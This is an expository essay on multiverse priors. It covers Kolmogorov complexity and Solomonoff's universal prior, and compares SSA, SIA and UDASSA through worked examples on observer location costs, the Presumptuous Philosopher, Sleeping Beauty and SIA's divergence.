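# Observation selection effects and the weight of universes in a multiverse prior

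## Priors over universes and the place of the observer

A multiverse prior assigns a weight to every possible universe before any observation. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists use such priors to work out what sort of universe an observer probably lives in. Universes with shorter descriptions usually get more weight, in keeping with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

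Suppose that two universes, A and B, both fit everything you see. They differ only in regions too distant for light to reach you, but B is so large that your surroundings recur in it, and a thousand people there have exactly your experiences, compared with one in A. How much weight should each universe get, and does it matter that you are in one of them? Algorithmic information theory, which studies how short a program for a given object can be, offers a way to compare the simplicity of A and B. Anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers may infer from their own existence, deals with how to account for the thousand people.

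### Description length

A program, in this theory, is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a Turing machine carries out. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an endless tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can take a number identifying any other Turing machine, along with an input, and reproduce what that machine would do with the input. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) explains that ordinary programming languages have the same power, so we can picture the universal machine, with little loss of accuracy, as a computer that runs Python.

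The description length of a string x, written K(x) and often called Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine output x and stop. Bédard's example is the first ten billion decimal digits of π. Sending them digit by digit, at four bits each, takes forty billion bits, but a very short program can print them all by summing a well-known series. Most strings cannot be compressed much. Fewer than one in four strings of a given length has a program more than two bits shorter than the string itself.

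We can treat a universe this way by writing its whole history as a string that gives its state at each successive moment. If the laws and starting state are simple, the program that generates this string stays short however large or old the universe becomes, because it contains only the laws and the starting state.

### The universal prior

The universal prior gives a string x the weight

m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x,

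where |p| is the length of p in bits. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff arrived at the idea, and Bédard explains it with a monkey at a computer that types bits at random. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), and m(x) is the probability that the machine ends up printing x.

Suppose that universe A has three programs, of 10, 12 and 12 bits, and that B has a single program of 13 bits. (Programs for real universes would be far longer, but only the differences in length affect the comparison.) Then

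m(A) = 1/1024 + 1/4096 + 1/4096 = 12/8192, and m(B) = 1/8192.

A gets twelve times the weight of B. Both universes predict what you see equally well, so your observations multiply both weights by the same factor and the ratio stays at 12 to 1. The 10-bit program alone supplies two thirds of A's weight. In general, m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)) and at most a constant multiple of it. People therefore tend to treat the weight as 2^(−K(x)), so that each additional bit of description halves it.

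The formula needs programs that mark their own end, as programs in real languages do. Solomonoff's original sum lacked this condition and was infinite, because some machine prints x whatever input follows its instructions. There are 2^n continuations of n bits, each with a factor of 2^(−n), so every length adds the same amount to the total. Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin added the requirement in the 1970s. No valid program is then the beginning of another, so the weights of all strings together cannot exceed 1.

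Arithmetic partly explains why short programs get more weight. There are infinitely many programs, and at most a thousand of them can each have a probability of 1/1000 or more, so any prior that covers them all must eventually give long programs very little. But this would still allow a prior to favor programs of a million bits over programs of ten, as long as the preference eventually ended. The exact halving per bit comes from treating the input as a series of fair coin tosses, an even-handed choice that the arithmetic doesn't require.

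Nobody can calculate the prior exactly, either. If a program could compute K(x) for any x, a slightly longer program could search all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description exceeds a billion bits. The longer program would need only about 60 bits to specify the number one billion, plus a fixed number for the search, so it would itself be a short description of that string, which is a contradiction. People can only approximate the prior by running all programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−|p|) to the total for x whenever a program p stops with x as its output. The total rises towards m(x), but they can't tell how far it still has to go. People who reason with the universal prior therefore treat it as an idealisation and argue about which of two descriptions would be longer, without computing either length.

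### The choice of machine

K(x) depends on the universal machine. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proved in the 1960s that the dependence has a limit. By the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V of the usual sort there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter that makes U behave like V. Putting this interpreter in front of any program for V gives a program for U that is longer by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that an additive constant in the length becomes a multiplicative constant in the prior weight.

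For most mathematical purposes this bound is enough, because c becomes negligible relative to the length of a long enough string. It is also enough for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when the universal prior predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the sequence's description length limits the number of wrong predictions, so a different machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. But this doesn't help someone comparing A with B. The two universes agree on everything you will ever observe, so a poor choice of machine produces no wrong predictions to learn from.

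Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004), expected c to be at most hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, for "reasonable" machines. A few hundred bits are negligible next to the text of *War and Peace*, which he had in mind, but a hundred bits change the ratio of two universes' prior weights by a factor of about 10^30. The theorem also doesn't require the machines to be reasonable. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that the constant becomes a fundamental problem for short strings, because for any given string there is a machine on which that string is as simple as possible. Someone who favors universe B could likewise pick a machine that prints B in response to a single bit.

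*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* states that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. This is probably true, but it leaves "reasonable" undefined. One could try to define it by admitting only machines for which some reference machine has a short interpreter, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* observes that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. If Kolmogorov's guess is about right, a gap of many thousands of bits between two universes should survive a switch between sensible machines, but a gap of three bits, as between A and B, may well not.

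### All computable universes

Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, meaning a way to predict the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols so far. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) applied the same mathematics to the cosmos. It imagines a Great Programmer who runs all possible universes, meaning all computable ones, on one Big Computer. The computer alternates between the programs, running a few steps of each at a time, so that a universe with an endless history does not keep the others from running. Schmidhuber pointed out that computing all universes this way may need much less information than a program for our universe alone.

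The physicist Max Tegmark has similarly argued that a multiverse can be a simpler hypothesis than a single universe. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which criticises the argument, sets out his analogy with whole numbers, in which a trivial program lists 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever, while a typical large number in the list takes many bits to specify. The arithmetic is right, but an observer inside the multiverse still wants to know which universe they are in, and specifying that universe requires the bits that the simpler description left out.

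Schmidhuber addresses that question in a later paper, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. Let h(y) equal 1 if the universe y contains you and 0 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that you are in a particular universe x with h(x) = 1 is proportional to its prior weight, P(x). Your existence rules out the universes without you but doesn't change the relative weights of the others, so on this calculation A is still favored 12 to 1.

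Schmidhuber assumes that our universe has a finite description. He grants that this is a strong assumption, though one with no physical evidence against it. If the outcomes of quantum events are truly random, a program for our exact history must list every one of them, so it gets very little weight. A universe that only looks random, because a short pseudorandom generator supplies the noise, gets far more. His calculation also ignores the number of observers, since h(y) is 1 whether y contains one copy of you or a thousand.

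### Observation selection effects

A fisherman whose net has a four-inch mesh finds that every fish in his catch is longer than four inches. The catch would look the same whether smaller fish were absent from the lake or plentiful, so he can't infer from it whether the lake has any.

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only situations with an observer in them can be observed. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) gives the example of temperature: nobody should expect to find themselves in an atmosphere at 10,000 kelvin, since humans could not survive there. The physicist Robert Dicke anticipated this principle in 1961, and Brandon Carter first stated it explicitly in 1974. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later built a general method on it, and distinguished the limits of an instrument from the further requirement that somebody be there to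 have the data.

Under one cosmological theory, almost every region of space might be mild enough for life, while under another only one region in a billion is. Inhabitants of either universe will find their own surroundings mild, so the mildness of ours is not evidence for the first theory unless there is a further argument that the number of inhabitants also matters.

### Two rules for counting observers

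Anthropic reasoners disagree about exactly that. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if chance had picked you from the observers of some reference class, for instance all human beings, within the world that actually exists. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you reason as if chance had picked you from all possible observers, so that a world gains weight in proportion to the number of observers in your situation. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, gives both as formulas. Let P be the prior weight of a world, n the number of observers in it who share all your evidence, and r the number in the reference class. Then, before rescaling so that everything sums to 1,

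- SSA gives the world the weight P × n/r;
- SIA gives it the weight P × n.

In one of Carlsmith's cases, God tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a white room if it lands heads, and a million people in white rooms if it lands tails. You wake up in a white room. On either outcome, everyone in the reference class is in your situation, so SSA leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. SIA multiplies the weight of tails by a million, because tails puts a million times as many people in your situation, and this lowers the probability of heads to about one in a million.

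SSA and SIA sometimes agree. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people either way, with one red jacket and nine blue ones on heads and ten red jackets on tails. You see that yours is red. Under SSA, you compare the share of people in red jackets, which is 1/10 on heads and 10/10 on tails. Under SIA, you compare the number of people in red jackets, which is one on heads and ten on tails. Both rules give heads a probability of 1/11. Someone who stayed at 1/2 would have learned nothing from the jacket, which is why Carlsmith thinks some such rule is unavoidable. But suppose the nine people in blue are replaced with nine chimpanzees in the jungle. SSA then gives heads 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to the reference class and 1/2 if they don't, while SIA gives 1/11 in both cases.

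Burock doubts that either rule has anything special to do with observers. Suppose a forest holds a pack of either five or ten wolves, each with probability 1/2, and somebody is bound to show you a wolf. Seeing it leaves the odds even. If both packs are in the forest and you happen to spot a wolf, it is twice as likely to come from the larger pack. The answer depends on how you came to see the wolf, and nobody knows of a process that assigns people to universes. This diagnosis seems right, but we still have to assign some probability. Carlsmith favors SIA, although both rules lead to paradoxes.

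The choice between SSA and SIA determines which of universes A and B is more probable. A's prior advantage was 12 to 1, and B has a thousand people with your experiences. Suppose B's reference class is also a thousand times as large as A's. Under SSA, the odds then stay at 12 to 1 in favour of A. Under SIA, they become 12 to 1000, or about 83 to 1 in favour of B. Each doubling of the observers in your situation offsets one more bit of description, so a millionfold increase offsets about twenty bits.

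Both rules start with the weight of the universe and then bring in the observer. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) instead tries to explain the observations themselves. One program generates a universe, and a second takes that universe as its input and extracts what a single subject observes in it. The same observations might come out of many universes, even one whose inhabitants simulate ours. But the second program also has a length, and the proposal known as UDASSA penalizes every bit of both programs.

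## The cost of locating an observer in a universe

A program that generates a universe prints the universe's whole history, and your observations are a very small part of it. The same laws and starting state also produce what people see in Lagos and Lima, and vast regions where nobody sees anything. Someone who knew the laws and starting state exactly, and could compute everything that follows from them, still couldn't say what you are looking at now without also knowing where you are in that history.

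The program in Tegmark's analogy, which lists the whole numbers forever, is an extreme case. In binary, its output eventually includes an exact record of your present experience in any format we choose. The program is far shorter than any plausible physics, but finding your record requires specifying its number, which is about as long as the record itself.

### Physics and location

A direct explanation of your observations is a program that runs our physics and then reads off what you observe. Let H be the length of the physics in bits, and L the length of the part that finds you and reads your observations. The weight of the whole program under the universal prior is

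2^(−H) × 2^(−L) = 2^(−(H + L)).

The location cost, L, covers a pointer, which picks out a region of space and time, and a readout, which turns the physical contents of that region into a string that records your observations. A pointer to your head would by itself return the states of an enormous number of particles. The readout has to specify which changes in those particles count as nerve signals, and in what order and format to write them down.

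Each extra bit needed to specify a universe's laws, or to locate you within it, halves the weight that universe contributes to your observations. Suppose another universe also contains your exact observations, and its laws take 20 more bits to specify than ours, but locating you in it takes 30 fewer bits. The total description is then 10 bits shorter, so that universe contributes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much weight to your observations as ours does.

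### UDASSA

The idea of weighting observers in this way comes from a mailing list of the 1990s, where people discussed the hypothesis that every possible universe exists. The programmer Wei Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, compared several ways to assign a weight to an observer-moment, meaning an observer's experience at one time. Let m be the universal prior, w a world, and N(w) the number of observer-moments in w. The weight of an observer-moment i in that world could be proportional to

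- m(i), the universal prior of the string that records i;
- m(w), the weight of the whole world;
- m(w)/N(w), the weight of the world divided equally among its observer-moments.

In the terms of the previous section, m(w) corresponds to SIA, and m(w)/N(w) to SSA with every observer-moment in the reference class. Dai rejected m(w) immediately because worlds that do nothing but count have short programs and contain very many observer-moments, so they would receive nearly all the weight. Dividing by N(w) removes that advantage, but calculating N(w) requires a definition of an observer, and the division makes no sense if N(w) is infinite. The rule m(i) is less sensitive to how observers are defined.

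UDASSA is the rule m(i), named for the "universal distribution" (another term for the universal prior) and the "absolute self-selection assumption". In *UD + ASSA* (2005), the cryptographer Hal Finney explains that under this assumption you regard your present observer-moment as a random selection from all observer-moments, and those with more weight are more likely to be yours. The computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed the same rule in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011) and later added a note crediting Dai with it. He contrasts it with the usual practice of choosing a universe with a simplicity prior and then using a separate principle to count the observers in it. UDASSA applies the simplicity prior directly to experiences, and the universe appears only as part of a program that prints an experience.

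The definition does not require such a program to contain a universe. Finney strongly suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. If this is right, the relevant length is H + L.

### How copies shorten the pointer

Suppose that our universe contains eight people with exactly your experiences, and that finding and reading each of them takes 300 bits. Eight different programs then print your observations, each with the weight 2^(−(H + 300)). Together they weigh 8 × 2^(−(H + 300)), which equals 2^(−(H + 297)), so eight copies have the same effect as a location cost three bits lower. In general, n copies that are equally easy to find give

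n × 2^(−(H + L)) = 2^(−(H + L − log2 n)),

and in this sense they shorten the pointer by log2 n bits.

Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, similarly expected two computers independently running the same AI program on the same inputs to give its experiences twice the weight that one would. But this holds only if each computer is as easy to locate as a single one would be. Christiano imagines a simulated mind on a computer two atoms thick, which is then split into two computers one atom thick. This doubles the number of copies but makes each harder to specify. If specifying a target half the size takes one extra bit, the total weight stays the same.

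It follows that a mind has more weight on a thick computer than on a thin one, though it would feel no difference. Similarly, Finney (2005) concludes in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* that we should be surprised to find ourselves among people who have miniaturised their minds or greatly sped them up, unless there are enough additional minds of this kind to compensate. These conclusions assume a pointer that picks out atoms or regions of space and time. A pointer that selects one computer from a list would give the thick computer no advantage.

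### Coordinates and searches

One kind of pointer gives coordinates. The program fixes an origin and units of length and time, divides the history of the universe into equal cells, and specifies the number of the cell that contains you. If the universe has volume V and lasts for a time T, and each cell has volume v and duration t, the number takes about

log2(V/v) + log2(T/t) bits.

A pointer can also work by searching. The program goes through the history in a fixed order and lists everything that passes a test for some type of thing, such as a star. It then chooses one item from the list with an index, which takes about log2 N bits if the list has N items. The code for the test makes the program longer, but the index doesn't have to distinguish between regions of empty space.

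The following figures are rough illustrative arithmetic and do not come from the literature on UDASSA. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so choosing one cubic metre takes about 268 bits. It is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so choosing one second takes another 59 bits. Choosing the Sun from a list of the roughly 10^23 stars would instead take about 76 bits. An Earth-sized planet has about 5 × 10^14 square metres of surface, so choosing one square metre takes about 49 more.

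| | Coordinates | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 268 bits | 76 + 49 = 125 bits |
| Time | 59 bits | 59 bits |
| Total | 327 bits | 184 bits, plus the code for the search |

The search needs 143 fewer bits than the coordinates to specify the place. It is the shorter pointer only if the code for recognising stars, finding the right planet and mapping its surface is less than 143 bits longer than the code that sets up the coordinates. That is a small difference, equivalent to about eighteen characters of ordinary text. But the coordinate code also has to define cells in an expanding universe, so either pointer could be shorter. Both totals leave out the readout, which may be much longer than either pointer but should be about the same length for both.

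Many other pointers are possible. A search could list civilisations instead of stars, which would make the index much shorter if civilisations are rare. A commenter on Christiano's post asks whether a program could locate someone as the person nearest to an easily described landmark, such as a supermassive black hole. If so, people near landmarks would have more weight than people with the same experiences elsewhere.

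### Density instead of number

With coordinates, n copies in a universe of volume V reduce the cost of the place to

log2(V/v) − log2 n = −log2(n × v/V).

The number of bits needed to locate you therefore depends on n/V, the number of copies per unit of volume. With a search, if n of the N items on the list lead to a copy of you, the index takes log2 N − log2 n bits, which depends on the share n/N. In both cases, a universe that is twice as large and has twice as many copies of you gets no additional weight. If the test is so specific that only your copies pass it, the index takes no bits, but you still need bits to locate yourself because the test has to contain a description of you.

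This changes the comparison between universes A and B, in which A has twelve times the prior weight but B has a thousand copies of you to A's one. Suppose that B is also a thousand times as large as A. Each pointer into B then needs about ten more bits, which lowers its weight by a factor of a thousand. The thousand copies cancel this reduction, so the odds stay at 12 to 1 in favour of A. If B were instead the same size as A but held a thousand copies of you, its weight would rise by the full factor of a thousand and B would be favoured, as under SIA. So UDASSA does not in general support the Presumptuous Philosopher, Nick Bostrom's character who is nearly certain of whichever theory has more observers.

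The density result assumes that every address of a given kind has the same length, which cannot be true in an infinite universe. Infinitely many addresses cannot share a finite weight equally, so some must be shorter than others, and the copies at short addresses get most of the weight. Weighting copies this way has an advantage over counting them, because the total weight stays finite even when there are infinitely many copies. Christiano thinks that it also explains why you are not a Boltzmann brain, a brain that random fluctuations briefly assemble out of surrounding matter. Such brains might vastly outnumber ordinary ones in a large enough universe. But if each requires a very long address, because nothing simple marks where it forms, together they may still not outweigh the ordinary ones.

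However, unequal addresses can favour some observers for reasons that seem arbitrary. Suppose a million identical people wake up in identical rooms with numbers on the outside of the doors, and the shortest pointer to each person uses the room number. A pointer to room 1 needs only a bit or two for the number, while a pointer to a typical room needs about twenty. You should then be far more confident of being in room 1 than in room 700,000. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, since the people are equally real and the length of a binary number seems to have nothing to do with who you are. An advocate can answer that the shortest pointer probably doesn't use door numbers, but whatever it does use will favour some people for a similarly odd reason.

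The density rule gives low weight to a large universe with few observers. Finney therefore predicts that the universe should not be much bigger than it needs to be for human beings to exist. The universe we see looks far bigger than that, unless observers are so improbable that a smaller universe would be unlikely to produce any.

Quantum mechanics makes the problem of size much worse. According to the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, and the number of branches grows exponentially. The physics program is short because it doesn't have to list the outcomes, but the pointer has to specify your location among all the branches. Finney worries that this leaves observers in such a universe with essentially no weight. He considers whether most branches somehow contain the same people, which he admits may seem absurd. He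 prefers to suppose a single history whose apparent randomness comes from a short pseudorandom generator, as Schmidhuber also proposed.

The difficulty is probably smaller than it looks, because branches that differ only in ways that have never affected your experience all contain copies of it, and these copies shorten the pointer. The remaining length reflects how improbable your experience is given the laws of physics, and a single-history program with truly random outcomes needs this extra length too. Christiano hopes for a more exact result, that the number of ways to specify an observer-moment follows the Born rule, which physicists use to calculate the probability of a quantum outcome by squaring the size of its amplitude. UDASSA would then explain why the Born rule works. If the number doesn't follow the rule, he would tentatively reject this version of the multiverse.

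### Solipsism

A commenter on Christiano's post argues that UDASSA favours solipsism, the view that only your own mind exists. Anyone with enough computing power can work out your mental state from a universe and a pointer to you, so a description of the mental state alone can't be longer than a description of the universe plus the pointer. The commenter concludes that a mind without a universe should get most of the weight.

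The conclusion doesn't follow from the inequality, which is correct up to a constant. The shortest program for your mental state may work by running a universe and finding that state inside it, in which case the shortest description of your mind already contains a universe. Christiano accepts the word "solipsism" in the sense that his prior applies only to subjective states, but he adds that other people's mental states are probably just as easy to describe, so they have weight too.

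The disagreement is then about which program is shortest. A record of one megabyte takes eight million bits to write out. A pointer takes a few hundred bits, and physicists can state the known laws in a few pages, so a universe with a pointer would be much shorter than the list even if the readout took a hundred thousand bits. (Chance events that show up in the record add bits to both methods.)

The commenter suggests that a program could also compress the list in some other way, or generate a universe much smaller and simpler than ours that happens to contain the same mental state. It is hard to say whether general relativity and quantum mechanics are implicit in what Socrates experienced, let alone in what a cow experiences. Christiano claims only that the universe gives the shortest description if he has seen enough of it. This seems plausible for somebody who has read about particle physics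 and looked through a telescope, but less plausible for Socrates.

The physicist Markus Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, develops a formal theory that also begins with the observer. It represents each momentary observation, including everything the observer remembers, as a finite binary string. After the observations x1, ..., xn, the probability that the observer sees y next is

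P(y | x1, ..., xn),

where P is the probability that a universal computer with random input prints y after printing the earlier strings. Müller does not assume an external world. He proves that, in the long run, the probabilities come close to those of some simple computable law, and that observations behave as if they were part of a larger computation that began in a simple state. He also considers an observer, Abby, who sees another, Bambi, in her world. Nothing in his postulates connects what Abby sees happen to Bambi with what Bambi herself is likely to see. But once Bambi has made enough observations, the two sets of probabilities agree.

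These theorems help answer the charge of solipsism, since they derive something like a shared world from a theory that starts with a single observer. They don't show that the shortest program for any actual person's experience runs our physics. Müller presents the theory as a proof of principle and doesn't claim that it describes how the world works. Its probabilities also concern what you will see next, whereas UDASSA weights your present observer-moment without linking it to later ones. Dai had set that link aside in 1998, arguing that nobody can test a probability of the form "I will observe X" from only their present experience and memories.

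Another commenter on Christiano's post worries that if simple experiences get more weight, people should see ten heads in a row more often than chance predicts, because it is a simpler sequence than an irregular mixture of heads and tails. Christiano replies that the shortest program for either experience describes the whole universe and a pointer, and has to specify how the coins landed. "All heads" may be slightly easier to specify, but the same small effect occurs in ordinary induction with the universal prior, where nobody regards it as a refutation.

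### The choice of machine and the edge of an observer

The length of the description needed to locate an observer depends on the choice of universal machine, as every description length does. *Computability of consciousness* describes a "measuring engine" relative to which a couch maps very simply to Einstein's brain. Such an engine in effect has the brain built in, so the readout can be short.

Finney points out that two machines could give opposite answers about whether a coin is more likely to land heads or tails, although only one of them can match what we experience. He hopes one machine will someday turn out to be the obvious standard, while Christiano says he has no idea how to choose. Kolmogorov guessed that program lengths on reasonable machines would differ by at most hundreds of bits, but the pointers in the table are only a few hundred bits long, so a change of machine could reverse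 the order of coordinates and search. The density result depends less on the choice of machine, because the programs for A and B can use the same kind of pointer, and a machine that makes it longer in one universe will usually do the same in the other.

A universe that no program can compute gets no weight, whichever machine is chosen. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) warned that an AI built on UDASSA could never accept an uncomputable phenomenon, whatever evidence it saw. By then he considered the theory flawed, though useful as a step towards something more general.

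People also disagree about where an observer ends. A commenter on Christiano's post asks why a fact in the notebook in front of you shouldn't be part of your observer-moment if an old memory that takes you a minute to recall is. It is also unclear whether a thermostat is an observer, or whether a patient with a severed connection between the brain's hemispheres is one observer or two. This is a serious problem for a rule that divides by the number of observers, because N(w) depends on the answers. It matters less for UDASSA, which needs only a string that records your observations. Including the notebook makes the string longer, but a comparison between A and B uses the same string in both universes, so most of the change cancels out. The problem remains when we compare one person's weight with another's, since we might draw the two boundaries differently.

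### Why you are not a quark

A readout that finds the thoughts of a primate in a cloud of atoms has to deal with complicated, high-level patterns. A readout that follows one quark would be much easier to write, because the physics program already contains quarks. Carlsmith asks why, under UDASSA, he is not a quark, or something else that is easy to specify in the language of physics.

Finney had noticed the same difficulty, and wrote that his rule seems to suggest that you might be a table or the number 3. He doesn't find this contradictory, since we are all unconscious at times, but he recommends comparing ourselves only with things of similar nature and complexity, among which we should expect to have a relatively high weight. Carlsmith grants that he may be asking more of UDASSA than of its rivals, since SSA and SIA also assume that you are an observer.

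The restriction is harmless when we compare explanations of the same observations. A program that prints the history of a quark doesn't print your observations, so it adds nothing to their weight, however short it is. But someone who used UDASSA to predict from scratch what sort of thing they would be should have expected something much simpler than a person.

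## How observer-counting rules change a universe's weight

Universe B can contain more than universe A in several ways, and SSA, SIA and UDASSA treat them differently. Keep A's prior weight at twelve times B's. B might be a thousand times as large as A, with a thousand times as many people who have your experiences and a thousand times as many observers of every other kind. It might hold the same population in a space no larger than A's. Or it might be the size of A and contain only one person with your experiences, but a thousand times as many observers overall. If SSA's reference class includes all observers, the favoured universe and the approximate odds are:

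| How B differs from A | SSA | SIA | UDASSA, with coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand times larger, equally crowded | A, 12 to 1 | B, 83 to 1 | A, 12 to 1 |
| Same size, a thousand times as crowded | A, 12 to 1 | B, 83 to 1 | B, 83 to 1 |
| Same size, a thousand times as many observers, but one like you | A, 12,000 to 1 | A, 12 to 1 | A, 12 to 1 |

UDASSA matches SSA in the first case and SIA in the other two. But if the shortest pointer picks you from a list of all observers, UDASSA matches SSA in every case.

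Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, gives a formula that covers both SSA and SIA. The weight of an observer-moment σ in a world w is proportional to

P(w) × µ(σ),

where P(w) is the prior weight of the world and µ(σ) is a weight for the observer-moment itself. SIA sets µ to 1 for everybody. SSA sets it to 1/r, where r is the number of observer-moments of the reference class in that world. UDASSA has the same form if µ(σ) is 2^(−L).

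Each rule multiplies a world's prior weight by the sum of µ over its inhabitants. Under SSA this factor is 1, however many inhabitants there are. Under UDASSA it is at most 1, because the weights of all valid pointers cannot sum to more than 1. Under SIA it is the number of observer-moments, which has no upper limit.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two, T1 and T2. Both imply a finite universe, but T2 implies a trillion times as many observers as T1. The theories are equally simple and fit all the data so far, and the physicists are about to run an experiment that will decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, since T2 is already a trillion times as likely as T1. If they run the experiment anyway and get a result that favours T1, with one chance in a billion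 that it is a mistake, the philosopher would still consider T2 a thousand times as likely.

Bostrom considers this fatal to SIA. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) argue in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* that the extra weight SIA gives T2 can't always come from treating your existence as evidence. A larger population is more likely to include you, but to give SIA's ratios in every case, the probability that you exist would have to keep growing in proportion to the number of observers, and no probability can exceed 1. A defender of SIA must instead build the preference for large populations into the prior, which means believing, before seeing any evidence, that a fair coin is more likely to land on whichever side creates more people.

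Carlsmith argues that SIA is still the better rule, and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. One reason is that the same reasoning looks right in small cases, such as the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

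Suppose the experimenters wake Sleeping Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, whether the coin lands heads or tails. She can't tell the four possible awakenings apart, so each has a probability of 1/4. If she then learns that it is not the Tuesday after heads, the other three remain equally likely, so heads has a probability of 1/3. In the original problem she sleeps through that Tuesday, and it is hard to see why this should change her answer when she is awake. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also gives 1/3, because tails puts twice as many awakenings in her situation. The presumptuous philosopher applies the same rule to two theories whose numbers of observers differ by a factor of a trillion.

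SSA also leads to presumptuous conclusions. In another of Bostrom's cases, a machine called the incubator creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100, and on tails it stops. You step out of your cell and see that it is number 1. On tails everyone is in cell 1, but on heads only one person in a hundred is, so SSA lowers the probability of heads to 1/101. SIA gives 1/2. Dorr and Arntzenius accept 1/101, but the calculation is the same before the coin is tossed. SSA therefore implies that the first person, on learning the rules and their cell number, should be confident at odds of 100 to 1 that a fair coin will land tails before anyone has tossed it. This seems at least as bad as the philosopher's conclusion. SSA's defenders can avoid it by leaving future people out of the reference class, but then the answer depends on a choice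 that the rule doesn't settle.

The physicist Sean Carroll objects to SSA with a case like the third row of the table. One theory predicts that ten trillion intelligent lizards live on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti, and another predicts that nobody lives there. If humans are the only other observers, SSA treats the fact that we aren't lizards as strong evidence for the second theory, even though nobody has observed the planet.

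Dorr and Arntzenius think SSA is right about this and defend it with a comparison. Suppose people with five toes on each foot have a tiny chance of evolving in any solar system. On one theory nobody else is likely to evolve, while on another people with six toes are ten thousand times as likely to evolve as people with five. Having five toes then favours the first theory by about ten thousand to one. We would accept this reasoning for a trait we had just discovered, such as the number of base pairs in our DNA, and it shouldn't matter that people have always known how many toes they have.

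*Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* replies that we identify Tau Ceti as a star some distance from us, so the lizard theory already implies that we are not the lizards, and our being human is no evidence against it. This is a good answer to Carroll's example as he words it, but it doesn't affect the theories about toes, which assign a probability to every solar system without placing us in any of them.

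The philosopher's confidence also depends on complete certainty about SIA, as *Reasons I hate the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment* points out. Someone who gives SIA a probability of 95%, and would otherwise give the two theories even odds, should give T2 a probability of about 97.5%, or 39 to 1. That sounds much less absurd than a trillion to one, but this reply only helps people who have a reason to give SIA 95% in the first place.

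UDASSA with coordinates doesn't favour T2 if the extra observers live in a proportionally larger universe, so the physicists should run their experiment.

I think the best reason to resist SIA is that the coin cases above fix the number of people in advance, whereas a theorist can propose any number.

 

Carlsmith grants that SIA can give too much weight to implausible claims about huge numbers of observers. Someone could claim that your closet contains Graham's number of copies of you, a number that can be defined in a few lines but is far too large to write out in digits. Under SIA, the number of copies can raise such a claim's weight by more than its implausibility lowers it.

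### Short programs with enormous populations

A description-length prior puts a figure on that implausibility. Under SIA, the weight of a universe U becomes

2^(−K(U)) × N(U),

where N(U) is now the number of observers in U who share your evidence. To turn these weights into probabilities, we have to divide each by the sum over all universes, and the sum is infinite.

Suppose a program made up of 1,000 bits plus a number k can create an observer with your evidence and copy them 2^k times. (The 1,000 is illustrative, and any other figure would give the same result.) Writing k in a form that marks its own end takes about 2 log2 k bits.

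- If k is 1,024, the program has 1,020 bits and creates 2^1024 observers, so the universe has a weight of 2^4, or 16.
- If k is 2,048, the program has 1,022 bits and creates 2^2048 observers, so the universe has a weight of 2^1026.

Adding two bits to the program has multiplied the weight by 2^1022, and the pattern continues for larger values of k. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* uses a similar sum to show that expected utility diverges for someone who places no upper limit on a universe's value. The paper's program contains all past observations, so no evidence can rule the universe out.

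A steeper penalty for length wouldn't help. Let B(n) be the largest finite number of observers that any program of at most n bits creates, and let f be any computable function. A program that contains n and the code for f can compute f(n) and create more than that many observers. Since n takes only about 2 log2 n bits to write, this program has fewer than n bits once n is large enough, so B(n) is greater than f(n). B therefore outgrows every computable function, and no computable penalty on length can offset this growth.

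SIA can still compare two particular universes, and it still favours B over A by 83 to 1 in the first two cases, but it can't give either a probability among all universes. The universes with fewer than any given finite number of observers have a finite total weight, which is a zero share of an infinite sum. An upper limit on population would make the sum finite, but nobody has a principled way to choose one. Carlsmith notes that expected utility theory has similar trouble with unbounded quantities and that people still use it. This is a fair defence of SIA for coin tosses, but it doesn't help someone who wants to apply SIA to every computable universe at once.

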